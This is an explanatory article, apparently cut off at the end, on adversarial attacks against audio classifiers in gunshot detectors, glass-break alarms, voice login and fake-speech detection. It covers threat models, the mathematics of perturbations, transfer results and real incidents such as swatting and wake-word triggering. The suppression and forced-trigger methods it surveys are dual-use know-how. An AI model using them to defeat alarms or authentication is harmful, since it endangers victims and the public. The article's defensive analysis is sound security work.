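# Adversarial robustness of audio classifiers that trigger high-stakes actions

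## How a sound becomes an alarm or a decision

An audio classifier takes in a stretch of sound and returns a label, such as "gunshot" or "this is the account holder", or a score. Many classifiers do harmless work, like sorting a sound library, but others trigger actions that can do serious harm if the classifier is wrong, such as sending out a patrol car or giving someone access to a bank account. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone crafts the sound to fool it.

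Five kinds of system matter here. Gunshot sensors on rooftops and poles report gunfire to the police. Glass-break detectors in homes set off the burglar alarm at the sound of a breaking pane. Voice login (speaker verification) decides whether a caller's voice belongs to the person they claim to be. Fake-speech detectors separate live human speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech. They often guard a voice login, so an attacker has to get past both. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) covers the two together. Industrial sound monitors detect failing equipment. Nam (2025), in *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event Detection*, tried such models on the noise of faulty tank engines and on electrical arcing at sea, as research case studies, not products.

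### From the bang to the dispatcher

Gunshot detection shows the whole chain from sound to alarm. Engineers at ShotSpotter, which now trades as SoundThinking, described their own version of it in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021).

A muzzle blast lasts about two milliseconds in the open, but echoes among buildings can spread its energy over several seconds. The sensors number 2 to 12 per square kilometre. Each has a microphone that turns air pressure into a voltage and a converter that measures the voltage 48,000 times a second. This process, called sampling, turns the sound into a list of numbers that can represent frequencies up to half the sampling rate, or 24,000 hertz.

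The sensor's computer looks for a sharp rise in loudness after relative quiet and drops any pulse below a set strength. It measures the first quarter of a second of each remaining pulse (total power, the shape of the rise and fall, and the spread of energy across pitches) and sends the results over a mobile data link to a central server. The server locates the gun by comparing when the sound reached each sensor. Sound travels about 343 metres in a second, so a sensor 343 metres further from the gun than another receives the bang about a second later. On a flat map, the calculation needs at least three sensors, and a fourth to rule out a second possible location.

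The system uses a classifier only at this stage. The server fetches two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors. This audio has already been downsampled to 12,000 samples a second, which removed everything above 6,000 hertz. The server builds a 19-tile image from each sensor's data, and a standard ResNet image classifier scores each image. Some tiles show the sound, while others show the time of day, the area covered by the sensors that responded, and recent incidents nearby, so the score can depend on information other than the sound.

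Most audio classifiers use a plainer picture, the spectrogram, which shows time along one side, pitch along the other and energy as brightness. Nam makes one by cutting audio sampled at 16,000 hertz into overlapping slices of 2,048 samples, with a new slice starting every 256 samples. The Fourier transform finds how much energy each slice has at each pitch. Nam then groups the pitches into 128 bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them (the mel scale) and takes logarithms so that faint components still register. Ten seconds of sound become about 625 columns of 128 numbers, or 80,000 in all. Nam's model turns these into a score between 0 and 1 for each type of sound in each short frame of time. This task, called sound event detection, is classification that also marks when each sound starts and stops and allows several sounds at once.

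The operator turns scores into decisions by setting a threshold, say 0.5, and counting only what lies above it. Nam's post-processing first discards any type of sound whose score for the whole clip is low, then replaces each frame's score with the median of the seven frames around it, a window of about 0.45 seconds. The median removes one-frame spikes. For an attacker to create a false event, at least four frames in some window of seven must end up above the threshold, which amounts to roughly a quarter of a second. ShotSpotter's post-processing instead combines the scores of the two pictures in a way meant to minimize missed gunshots.

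The alert goes to the police dispatch system or to officers' phones. *Gunshot Detection*, a guide for police (Mares, 2022), puts the delay at a few seconds for fully automatic systems and about a minute for systems with human review. *Police Technology*, from the Illinois state agency ICJIA, gives 45 seconds at most. In its *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions*, SoundThinking promises an alert in under 60 seconds, including human review. An alert may bring more than a patrol car, since SoundThinking advertises connections that point cameras at the location, send a drone there and prompt nearby licence-plate readers to search for vehicles.

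The chain can work well when nobody is trying to fool it, as in tests in Pittsburgh in December 2018. Police fired 324 shots in 162 tests, and Calhoun and colleagues report that the system detected every incident and placed 96.9% of them within 25 metres. These results come from the company that makes the system.

### Where an attacker can enter

The first way to attack the system is to make a noise near a sensor or play a prepared one through a loudspeaker. An attack is "over the air" when a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. The attacker needs no access to the equipment but has to overcome distance, echo and wind. Against a gunshot network, the sound also has to reach several sensors at plausible times.

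The second point open to tampering is the microphone. Anyone who can reach it can cover it, muffle it or hold a small speaker against it. Calhoun and colleagues mention that courts routinely strike sensor locations from trial records. The stated reason is the risk of retaliation against property owners, but keeping the locations secret also makes this kind of tampering harder.

The third stage is the file, which stores the sound as a list of numbers. ShotSpotter's sensors keep the thinned audio for 30 hours. On a phone line or in a banking app, a caller may be able to feed in a prepared recording directly, without playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. Most laboratory attacks edit files because this gives the attacker control over every sample. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, also distinguishes digital attacks, which alter the waveform, from physical attacks, which manipulate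 the signal in the world. A successful digital attack does not establish that a physical one would work.

The last point of attack is the network. Someone who can forge a message from a sensor to the server, or from the server to the dispatcher, can cause a false alarm without producing any sound. This is ordinary computer intrusion, and a more robust classifier does not prevent it.

### Two errors, by accident and on purpose

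Mares defines a false positive in gunshot detection as another sound that the system reports as gunfire, and a false negative as gunfire that the system misses or classifies as something else. Both errors can occur without an attacker. High wind, thunder and rain, for example, can drown out a shot. Mares adds that the true error rates are hard to establish. Calhoun and colleagues attribute this to a lack of evidence, since the vast majority of incidents have no shell casings or video to confirm what happened. This lack of evidence also affects the classifier's training, because human reviewers supplied the labels and some are presumably wrong.

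An attacker can cause either error deliberately. A forced trigger makes the system act when the event did not happen, and suppression keeps it from acting when the event did happen. The same terms apply to voice login, where the event is the account holder speaking, and to fake-speech detectors, where it is the arrival of fake speech.

| System | Forced trigger | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Gunshot sensors | Police go out to a shooting that never took place | Gunfire brings no alert |
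| Glass-break detector | The alarm sounds with every window whole | A burglar breaks the pane and no alarm sounds |
| Voice login | The account opens for an impostor | The system turns away the real account holder |
| Fake-speech detector | The system flags a live caller as fake | A synthetic voice passes as live |
| Industrial sound monitor | A healthy machine stops | A fault goes unreported |

A thief with a cloned voice therefore needs a forced trigger against the login and suppression against the fake-speech detector, with the same recording.

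Lowering the threshold catches more real gunshots but also causes more false alarms from fireworks, and raising it does the reverse. Rules for combining scores involve the same tradeoff. If a system alerts when either of two sensors gives a high score, an attacker needs to fool only one sensor to cause a false alarm but both to suppress a real alert.

### How a small change can flip the answer

An attacker might force a trigger simply by playing a recording of gunfire or setting off a firecracker. A subtler method is an adversarial perturbation, a change to the sound chosen to make the classifier err, often so slight that a person hears nothing odd. Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, distinguish untargeted attacks, where any wrong label will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker picks the label. Their example of a serious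 mistake is a surveillance system that classifies an explosion as a benign sound.

Write $x$ for the sound, $\delta$ for the change, $f$ for the classifier and $y_{\text{target}}$ for the label the attacker wants. The targeted attack is then

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

$L$ is the loss, which is large when the output is far from the attacker's label and small when it is near. $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum the attacker allows. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) applies a formula of this form to software that cleans up noisy speech. This software is not a classifier, but the procedure is the same. The attacker computes which way to change each number to reduce the loss, takes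 a small step that way, shrinks the total change back to the limit if it exceeds it, and repeats, 150 times in this paper.

Suppose a sound is the pair of numbers (4, 3) and the classifier computes $z = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 0.8$. It then converts $z$ into a score with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Here $z = 12 - 12 - 0.8 = -0.8$ and the score is 0.31, which is below the alert threshold of 0.5, so the classifier raises no alert. For the label "gunshot", a standard loss is minus the natural logarithm of the score, which here is 1.17. *Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (Pan, 2025) presents this loss as binary cross-entropy.

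Suppose the attacker makes a change of length 0.2. The best direction raises the first number and lowers the second in proportion to their weights, 3 and 4, which gives $\delta = (0.12, -0.16)$. The sound becomes (4.12, 2.84), $z$ rises to 0.2, the score rises to 0.55, the loss falls to 0.60, and the system sends an alert. A change of the same length in the direction (0.16, 0.12) leaves $z$ unchanged. Most of the energy in random noise goes into directions like this one, while an attacker who can compute the best direction can put the whole change into it. In this toy example, a change must have a length of at least 0.16 to bring the score up to the threshold.

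Real sounds contain many samples, which helps an attacker because small changes to each can add up. If a classifier computed a weighted sum of 16,000 samples, each with a weight of 0.1, changing every sample by 0.001 in the right direction would shift the total by 1.6. Neural networks are not simple sums, but Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier work on images that attributed adversarial examples to the networks' near-linear behaviour in high dimensions. Finding the right direction is easiest in a white-box attack, where the attacker knows the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most observe the model's outputs.

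Researchers usually state the size of the change as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. The "signal" is the original sound and the "noise" is what the attacker added:

$$\text{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|}{\|\delta\|} .$$

A higher SNR means the attack is quieter relative to the original sound. At 0 dB the two are equally strong. At 20 dB the logarithm is 1, so the original has ten times the amplitude of the addition and a hundred times its energy. At 40 dB it has a hundred times the amplitude. In the toy example, the sound has length 5 and the change has length 0.2, a ratio of 25, or about 28 dB.

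A given SNR does not guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible. *TransferBreaker* (2026) works at 27 dB, where the perturbation has about one five-hundredth of the energy of the speech, and finds that it may still be faintly audible as a hiss in the pauses between words, where there is no speech to mask it. Makarov and colleagues therefore also steer the perturbation towards moments and pitches where the original sound masks it. In their white-box attacks on audio files, with no limit on the perturbation, the cleaned-up speech matched the attacker's chosen sentence almost word for word, but the perturbation was stronger than the original sound (−2.9 dB). When they held the SNR to around 32 dB, the attack mostly failed.

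### The list of sounds can change after installation

An attacker can only force labels that the system has, and the vendor can change those labels after the microphones are installed. Flock Safety, an American company best known for licence-plate cameras, sells a gunshot detector called Raven. An early press release, Police1's *Flock Safety reveals expanded product suite*, mentions audio alerts for gunshots only. In October 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported that Flock was rolling out detection of "human distress" (Guariglia, *Flock’s Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices*). According to the article, as reposted by SoylentNews under the same title, Flock's advertisement showed police receiving an alert for "screaming", and the feature would run on Raven microphones already in place across cities.

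Flock first replaced the mention of screams with wording about distress, and later said it had removed the function for the customers who were testing it, according to UA.News' *Flock CEO says microphones detect only gunshots*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in 2026, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, described what remained as "just gunshots".

His own company's website gave a wider list. TechRadar's *Flock CEO says ‘we shouldn’t pause progress’ of its ALPR cameras* (2026) quotes it as offering alerts for car crashes, fireworks and "sideshows", which are impromptu gatherings where drivers perform stunts in the street. A Flock spokesperson confirmed that list and added that the technology "does not currently detect human screaming or distress". Cybernews' *Flock CEO talks progress, gunshots and firing rogue police departments* carries the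 same statement. Because the website and the spokesperson agree, theirs is the better account of the product in late 2026. The word "currently" does not rule out adding this later, and Flock's FAQ, as UA.News reports it, describes a library of sounds that keeps expanding with customers' needs.

Each label added to the classifier gives an attacker another false event to try to produce. If the vendor retrains the model to add the label, the boundaries around the old labels can also move, and an earlier test of how easily a firework passes for a gunshot no longer describes the deployed classifier.

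## Deciding who might attack and what each error does

A classifier may meet more kinds of manipulated sound than anyone has time to test, so whoever deploys one has to decide which matter. Security engineers record that decision in a threat model, a short written account of who might attack, what they could do and what would follow if they succeeded. Machine-learning research mostly relies on one standard threat model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes it as counting a network as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test examples correctly, and says it remains unclear how this applies to real deployments. That definition leaves out the attacker's motive, access and number of tries, which differ a good deal between a burglar and a bank thief.

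### Writing the threat model

The analysis starts with who gains from each error, because it is usually not the same person. A burglar gains when a glass-break detector stays silent, while a false alarm at three in the morning serves a neighbour with a grudge. The burglar might also want false alarms, if a week of them would persuade the owner to switch the detector off.

Attackers also differ in what they can reach. The burglar can reach the street and the outside of the window, a fraudulent caller has the phone line, and on a factory floor the likely attacker is someone who works there. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that a model customers never interact with is less likely to be attacked this way than a fraud model they interact with all day.

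The next question is what the attacker knows. Raff and colleagues place a grey-box attacker, who knows some details but not others, between the white-box and black-box cases. Vendors and researchers supply many of the details this attacker knows. For instance, ShotSpotter's own engineers published the type of classifier they used and the range of pitches it received.

The number of tries matters more than it seems to. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

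$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in twenty tries. If a bank locks an account after three failures, the chance falls to 14% for that account, but a thief who makes three calls to each of a hundred accounts can still expect to open about fourteen. Independence is a strong assumption, because an unchanged classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same file over a clean digital line. Repetition helps only if something varies, such as the room, the wording or the voice.

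Some failed attempts are also easier to notice than others. A bank can log every rejected caller, but a burglar can buy the same model of alarm and practise at home as often as he likes, which is much harder to notice. An attacker can't buy a city's gunshot detection network to practise on.

The last entry is the damage. Raff and colleagues define the risk from an attack as its probability times its cost, and they warn against assuming that deliberate and accidental errors have the same cost. In their example, a model approves a loan by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money, or a court can compel them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate, so the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. The same applies to a detector for breaking glass in a home. Most of the breaks are dropped tumblers, which it can miss with little harm, but a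 burglar needs it to miss a break-in.

### The cheapest means that works

An attacker might use masking noise, playback of a recording, imitation, synthetic speech or computed perturbations, listed here roughly in order of effort. *Safety in Embodied AI* treats the jamming and spoofing of sensors separately from adversarial perturbations. Masking noise is a form of jamming and playback is a form of spoofing, so a model that withstands small computed perturbations may still have no protection against either.

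An attacker can play masking noise through a loudspeaker without knowing anything about the model. *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems* (dos Santos and Nilizadeh, 2021) uses this method in its threat model for a home alarm. The attacker is a burglar who knows nothing about the training data or the algorithm and may plan for weeks. The noise can be audible because bystanders would take it for traffic or music. The paper excludes perturbations computed for a particular audio file because an attacker might find them hard to reproduce and inject in practice.

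They then tried the noise on Google's Nest speakers, which could listen for breaking glass. They smashed 48 bottles, cups and plates one or two metres from the devices. With no added noise, the devices detected 6 of 18 breaks. With background noise from a portable loudspeaker, which raised the sound level in the room from 60 to 70 decibels, they detected 2 of 18, and with white noise at 75 decibels 1 of 12. These are small numbers. If noise made no difference at all, chance alone would produce a gap this wide in this direction about 5% of the time, counting the two kinds of noise together. The result in quiet conditions is more troubling, because the devices missed two breaks in three with nobody attacking them. The cheapest way to suppress that alarm was to do nothing. (Crockery is not a window pane, and the devices may do better on panes.)

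A person who wants to hide gunfire may not need a loudspeaker, because Independence Day fireworks provide masking noise on two predictable nights each year. ShotSpotter says its sensors picked up 500 million loud pulses on 3 and 4 July 2022. That figure counts loud noises, not missed shots, so it doesn't give an error rate.

Playback needs a recording and something to play it on, and its natural use is the forced trigger. It does not always work. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh played fifteen recordings of breaking glass to the Nest devices, and none set them off. Real glass succeeded a third of the time. If recordings worked as well, the chance of fifteen misses in a row would be about 1 in 440, so the devices did respond less to recordings. But fifteen misses are also consistent with a success rate of up to about 18%, which a patient attacker could use.

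Imitation means producing a different sound that resembles the one the classifier is meant to detect, such as a firecracker for a gunshot, a hammer on a casing for a failing bearing, or a mimic's voice for the account holder's. A firecracker works better against a gunshot network than a small speaker held to one microphone, because a real bang reaches all the sensors at consistent times. Synthetic speech requires software and a sample of the victim's voice, and is useful only against systems that listen to voices.

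A computed perturbation requires the most from the attacker. They need the model, a good substitute for it, or many chances to see its scores. They also need the skill to run the calculation and a way to deliver the result without room acoustics or the phone line spoiling it.

The means to plan for is the cheapest one that is sufficient for the attacker's purpose. Write $c_m$ for what means $m$ costs the attacker and $S$ for the set of means that would work. The price of an attack is then

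$$C=\min_{m\in S} c_m .$$

Suppose a firecracker costs 5 dollars, a computed perturbation takes 5,000 dollars' worth of skilled work, and either would bring the police. A defence that doubles the cost of the perturbation leaves $C$ at 5 dollars, because an attacker can still use the firecracker.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, point to abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports a failure to identify any attacker who crafted a real-world attack by computing gradients, which give the best direction for a perturbation. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports that the most practical attacks on software that watches computer networks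 for intruders are blind changes, which need neither knowledge of the model nor any queries to it. Neither of these last two papers is about sound, but the case for expecting simple tactics is probably stronger there, because anyone can set off a firecracker near a microphone.

A good objection to planning this way is that $S$ changes. Once a bank adds a detector for replayed speech, plain playback may drop out of the set, and a harder method becomes the easiest one left. A human reviewer who listens to each clip can likewise rule out loud noise. Attacks also get easier. Computing a perturbation may take months, but once someone has done it, the next attacker may need only the file. The ranking therefore has to be redone after every new defence. It also helps to ask, as Raff and colleagues do, whether an ordinary measure would solve the problem without a hardened model. One such measure is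 locking an account after three failed calls, which works the same way whatever sound the caller used.

### Three systems compared

The table gives the threat model for a city gunshot detection network, a bank's voice login and a factory fault monitor. Its entries are inferences from how such systems work, not records of attacks. The bank and factory columns draw on no documented cases here.

| | City gunshot network | Bank voice login | Factory fault monitor |
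|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a forced trigger | A hoaxer, or someone who wants patrols elsewhere | A thief | A saboteur or extortionist who wants the line stopped |
| Who gains from suppression | Someone who fires a gun | Someone who wants the customer locked out | Someone hiding damage, or a shift that dislikes stoppages |
| What they can reach | The street, perhaps one sensor | The phone line, perhaps a file sent through an app | The room, the microphone, perhaps the data feed |
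| What they know | Brochures and published papers | The login procedure and the victim's voice | Possibly everything, if they maintain the system |
| Number of tries | Many, each with some risk of a witness | A few per account, across many accounts | Many |
| Is a failed try noticed? | Rarely, among other street noise | Yes, if someone reads the log of rejected calls | Rarely, on a noisy floor |
| Cheapest means for a forced trigger | A firecracker | A recording, or a cloned voice if replay fails | A recording of a failing machine |
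| Cheapest means of suppression | Waiting for fireworks | Noise on the line | A covered microphone |
| Worse error | Depends on the response: either can cost a life | Forced trigger | Suppression, where the fault is dangerous |

The maintenance engineer in the factory column is the only attacker in the table who might have white-box knowledge and be able to edit the data feed, and so could deliver a computed perturbation intact. But the engineer could more easily cover or unplug the microphone. A simple level meter would detect the drop in sound level, so the engineer has reason to use a perturbation only if the factory checks that the microphone is working. A factory without a level meter therefore has little reason to harden its model first.

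### Missed events leave no record

Someone can investigate a forced trigger because it leaves an alert with a time, a place and usually a recording, whereas a successful suppression leaves nothing in the system's own records.

Suppose a city has 1,000 shootings a year and its detection network reports 900 of them, along with 100 bangs that were not gunfire. The log would hold 1,000 alerts. Investigating every alert could in principle reveal all 100 false ones but none of the 100 missed shootings. If attackers then learned to suppress alerts for another 50 shootings, the log would shrink to 950 entries and the city would appear to have had fewer shootings.

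Evidence of suppression has to come from outside the classifier, such as an emergency call, a hospital admitting a gunshot victim, a customer complaint or a broken machine. This evidence can arrive late or never. A shot that hits nobody on a noisy night may leave only a casing. The operator can also stage events, as the police did when they fired test shots in Pittsburgh, and count how many the system misses. This measures accidental misses well, but it measures deliberate ones only if the testers also try to suppress detection as an attacker would.

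Police who answer an alert and find nothing cannot easily tell a prankster's firecracker from gunfire that left no trace, so forced triggers can pass for ordinary unconfirmed alerts. Forced triggers still leave a record of times and addresses, and a pattern in that record can expose an attacker. Suppression attacks leave no such record, so a low number of known cases is weak evidence that few took place.

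### What has happened in the field

Sound has triggered wrong responses outside the laboratory, though most documented cases were accidents or fooled people instead of classifiers. In one accident in 2017, a television presenter in San Diego repeated on air a child's remark about ordering a doll's house through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. According to BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment*, Echo speakers in some viewers' homes reportedly woke and tried to order doll's houses. Such assistants use an audio classifier to detect their wake word, and here the classifier detected it correctly but could not tell that it came from a television.

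A far more serious accident happened in Chicago on 25 January 2024. According to a preliminary account by the city's Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA, 2024), three officers responding to a ShotSpotter alert saw a boy standing near a house. As one officer got out of the car, there was a loud bang, which later turned out to be fireworks. That officer fired towards the boy and missed. Nobody had used a gun against the police, and they recovered no weapon. Hochhauser, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns against ShotSpotter, adds that the police first said they had fired at a "man" who had fired on them.

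COPA's statement does not give the cause of the alert, so this case does not show that fireworks fooled a gunshot detector. The bang that led to the shot came after the officers arrived, and it deceived a person rather than the detector. The case still belongs in a threat model because an alert sends armed people who expect a gunman, and they hear the next ambiguous sound with that expectation. An attacker who forces an alert can therefore cause much more harm than a wasted trip.

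The clearest deliberate cases bypass classifiers altogether. In swatting, a caller reports a fake violent emergency to bring armed police to an address. Hoaxers did this to American universities in August 2025, with gunshot sounds in the background of several calls. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*, the dispatcher at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga noted two gunshots during the call, and about an hour passed before the university announced that police had found no evidence of a threat. The Center's analysts attributed calls about at least ten universities, over five days, to a group called Purgatory. WHYY's *After Villanova shooting hoax, fake reports of active shooters stir fear* (2025) counts at least twelve campuses, including false alarms, and describes universities texting everyone on campus to "run,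 hide, fight".

In April 2026 prosecutors charged a juvenile over these calls. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”* describes callers who want to harass rivals or impress their online communities, and it alleges that this defendant picked the universities at random. The allegations remain unproven, but a threat model that lists only people with a reason to dislike the target would leave out such an attacker.

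Hoaxers also make many attempts. PolitiFact cites a database that recorded 853 swatting incidents at American schools between January 2023 and June 2024, though not all involved gunshot sounds. In a case that ended in a guilty plea, the U.S. Secret Service (2025) quotes a member of a swatting ring who boasted, in claims nobody has audited, of "25+ swattings today" and of wasting more than 500,000 dollars of public money in two days. A hoaxer can phone from another continent to send armed police to an address, whereas triggering a gunshot network with a firecracker requires someone on the spot. The network therefore becomes attractive to a hoaxer only if dispatchers become harder to fool than the microphones, or if the hoaxer would rather not leave a voice and a phone record.

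Two documented cases count as deliberate attacks on deployed audio systems, and both used playback. In April 2017 Burger King broadcast a television advertisement in which an actor spoke the wake phrase for Google Home speakers and asked about the Whopper. Fortune (2017) reports that the sound triggered speakers through the air in viewers' homes, and they began to read out the Wikipedia entry on the burger. Google quickly blocked the advertisement, but Burger King got round this defence the same evening by broadcasting slightly different versions. The company said they "100% triggered" the speakers, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017), but this is an advertiser's claim, not a measurement. Nothing in either report suggests that Burger King needed to know anything about Google's model.

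The attack in the other case failed. In mid-2021, a sergeant in Alameda County, California, played a Taylor Swift song on his phone while activists filmed him, and said on camera that he was doing it so they could not post the video on YouTube. EFF explains that copyright filters compare the sound in an upload with a database of protected works, and that a few seconds of matching audio can be enough to block a video. Such a filter is a matcher and not quite a classifier in the usual sense, but the sergeant was still trying to force it to trigger. The activists got their video onto YouTube anyway, as Common Dreams (2021) reports, and according to KQED the sergeant came under investigation.

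None of these incidents involved a computed perturbation, and none of the works named in this section documents a criminal using one against a deployed audio classifier. Such attacks may still have happened. The works on real attackers deal with machine learning in general or with computer networks, and none of them searched fraud or burglary cases for manipulated sound. A faint perturbation that suppressed an alert would also be among the hardest attacks to notice afterwards. The field record supports putting firecrackers, recordings and hoax calls at the top of the list of threats, but evidence of how dangerous computed perturbations would be if an attacker took the trouble to use them has to come from experiments.

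## Testing with perturbations computed against the model

In the strongest laboratory test, the tester has the model's parameters and the exact recording, and can change every sample in the file. Few real attackers have this much access, but the tester can produce any perturbation that a weaker attacker could, so this test comes closest to showing the worst that a perturbation of a given size can do.

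### How the tester computes the change

The tester first decides which wrong label the model should output. To force a trigger, the tester targets the event's own label, for example by perturbing a clip of street noise towards "gunshot". To suppress a trigger, the tester can target a harmless label such as "dog bark" or accept any label except the correct one.

Next comes the gradient, a list with one number per audio sample that gives how fast the loss would rise if that sample rose slightly. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients for the model's weights. The tester leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the sound instead. Many attacks keep only the sign of each number and move every sample by the same small amount $\beta$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

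$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\tau,\,\tau]}\big(\delta - \beta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

The clip operation limits the change in each sample to $\tau$. Audio samples usually range from −1 to 1, so with $\tau = 0.02$ each one can change by up to 2% of the maximum amplitude.

For the earlier toy sound (4, 3), $z = 3x_1 - 4x_2 - 0.8$ starts at −0.8, and the alert threshold is a score of 0.5. The loss for "gunshot" falls when the first number rises and the second falls, so with $\beta = 0.05$ each step raises $z$ by 0.05 × (3 + 4) = 0.35. Three steps raise $z$ to 0.25 and the score to 0.56, which triggers an alert. But if the limit $\tau$ is 0.1, clipping undoes the third step, the score stays at 0.475 and the attack fails. The classifier withstands this attack at a limit of 0.1 but not at 0.15, so a robustness figure means very little without its limit.

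The tester also needs a rule for when to stop each attack. Stopping as soon as the label flips gives a quiet perturbation that only just works, while continuing until the model gives the new label a high probability produces a louder one that is harder to undo. Subramanian, Pankajakshan and colleagues stopped when the output probability passed 0.95, the SNR fell below 20 dB or the attack passed 5,000 steps (*A Study on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, 2020). They chose this rule for speed and accepted that slower tuning would find better attacks. An attack that runs out of steps is counted as a failure, which makes the classifier look more robust, even if a longer run would have succeeded.

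### One step or many

Early work on sound classifiers shows how much the choice of attack matters. In 2019, Subramanian and colleagues attacked five open-source models from a competition, which sorted sounds into 41 classes with 81% to 90% accuracy. They used 246 clips and counted any change of label as a success. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB succeeded 21% of the time. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single signed gradient step, succeeded 31% of the time at the same SNR.

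Two other attacks in the paper repeat the calculation. DeepFool treats the boundary between labels as straight, moves towards it and then recalculates. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimizes the size of the change and the loss together. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time with far quieter perturbations than the single-step attack, at average SNRs of 42 and 46 dB. The paper's figures for the separate models average about 50 and 51 dB, so its summary may understate how quiet the perturbations were. Testing with only the single-step attack would have suggested that the models resisted more than two-thirds of attacks.

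*Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) shows the same gap with a newer classifier, CNN14, on recordings of city sounds, this time with attacks that aim for a chosen label. A one-step attack succeeded 12% of the time, a ten-step attack 30%, and the Carlini and Wagner attack 92%. The ten-step attack was weaker than it had to be because each step was as large as the total change allowed, so it could jump between extremes but not settle between them. The comparison also doesn't control for the loudness of the perturbations, since the Carlini and Wagner attack had no fixed limit on the change and the paper gives no SNRs. It still shows how a badly configured attack can make a classifier look robust.

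In tests on musical instruments, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that a classifier is easier to push toward a label that sounds like the original. Making the classifier mistake a cello for a snare drum took no more change than making it mistake the cello for a violin. These results give a tester no reason to try only labels that sound alike, such as fireworks and gunshots. Some of the targeted changes were so small, with average SNRs of 93 to 109 dB, that they might be lost when the clip is saved. Saving to an ordinary 16-bit audio file adds rounding noise about 98 dB below a tone at full volume. The tester should therefore save each altered clip, load it again and score the reloaded version.

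### Attackers without the model or the recording

Someone who can see a model's scores doesn't need its gradients. In *SirenAttack*, Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) used particle swarm optimization, which starts with a set of random perturbations, scores each one, and moves them all towards the best found so far. They tested it on suppression, making classifiers label threatening sounds as ordinary ones, with 150 pairs of sounds from each of three datasets and three fairly simple classifiers. Between 80% and 93% of attempts succeeded, including some that made the classifiers label gunshots as dog barks. The attack took about four and a half to ten minutes per clip.

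The perturbations were loud, with average SNRs between 13 and 22 dB, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that working without gradients adds noise. The attack also needs the score for every label, which a deployed alarm doesn't need to expose. An attacker gets much less information from an alarm that only sounds or stays silent.

An attacker who sees no scores can compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the real one. In the 2019 experiments, at most 10% of attacks transferred between any two models. In the 2020 study, Subramanian and colleagues attacked a network called VGG13 on 1,479 clips and tested the perturbed clips on four other models. The attacks succeeded 41% and 44% of the time on the two models that shared VGG13's spectrogram settings, 9% of the time on a model with different spectrogram settings, and 4.5% of the time on a model that took the raw waveform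 as input.

The rise since 2019 is probably partly due to loudness, because these attacks averaged about 29 dB and continued until the substitute was confident. The study had no random-noise control, so noise alone might also explain some of the lowest figures. The attacks were less successful at making the real model output the attacker's chosen label, with rates of 24% and 31% for the two similar models and 0.2% for the others. These lower rates apply to an attacker who wants a false gunshot alert, while the earlier, higher rates apply to one who only wants a gunshot missed. The label "fireworks" transferred unusually well, at 88% on one model, which is a problem for anyone building a gunshot detector.

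Based on these numbers, keeping the spectrogram settings secret seems to give some protection. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022) also found that the input format matters, with less transfer between models that used MFCCs, a more compressed summary of the spectrum, than between models that used ordinary spectrograms. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports almost no transfer between different designs of software that cleans up speech when the perturbation is inaudible to humans.

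But the protection may not last. Tian, Long and colleagues, in *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, tried to make attacks transfer between spectrogram and waveform models, where they note that earlier attacks consistently failed. Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Time Shuffle*, cut the audio into segments and shuffle them while computing gradients, so that the perturbation depends less on any one model. They report that this raises transfer by about 15% for speaker verification and 6% for keyword spotting.

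The attacker may also lack the recording when computing the perturbation. A burglar, for example, cannot edit the sound of a window that has not yet broken. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (2019) demonstrated, for both environmental sounds and speech, that a single perturbation computed in advance can fool a classifier on many different clips.

### Inserting or deleting one event

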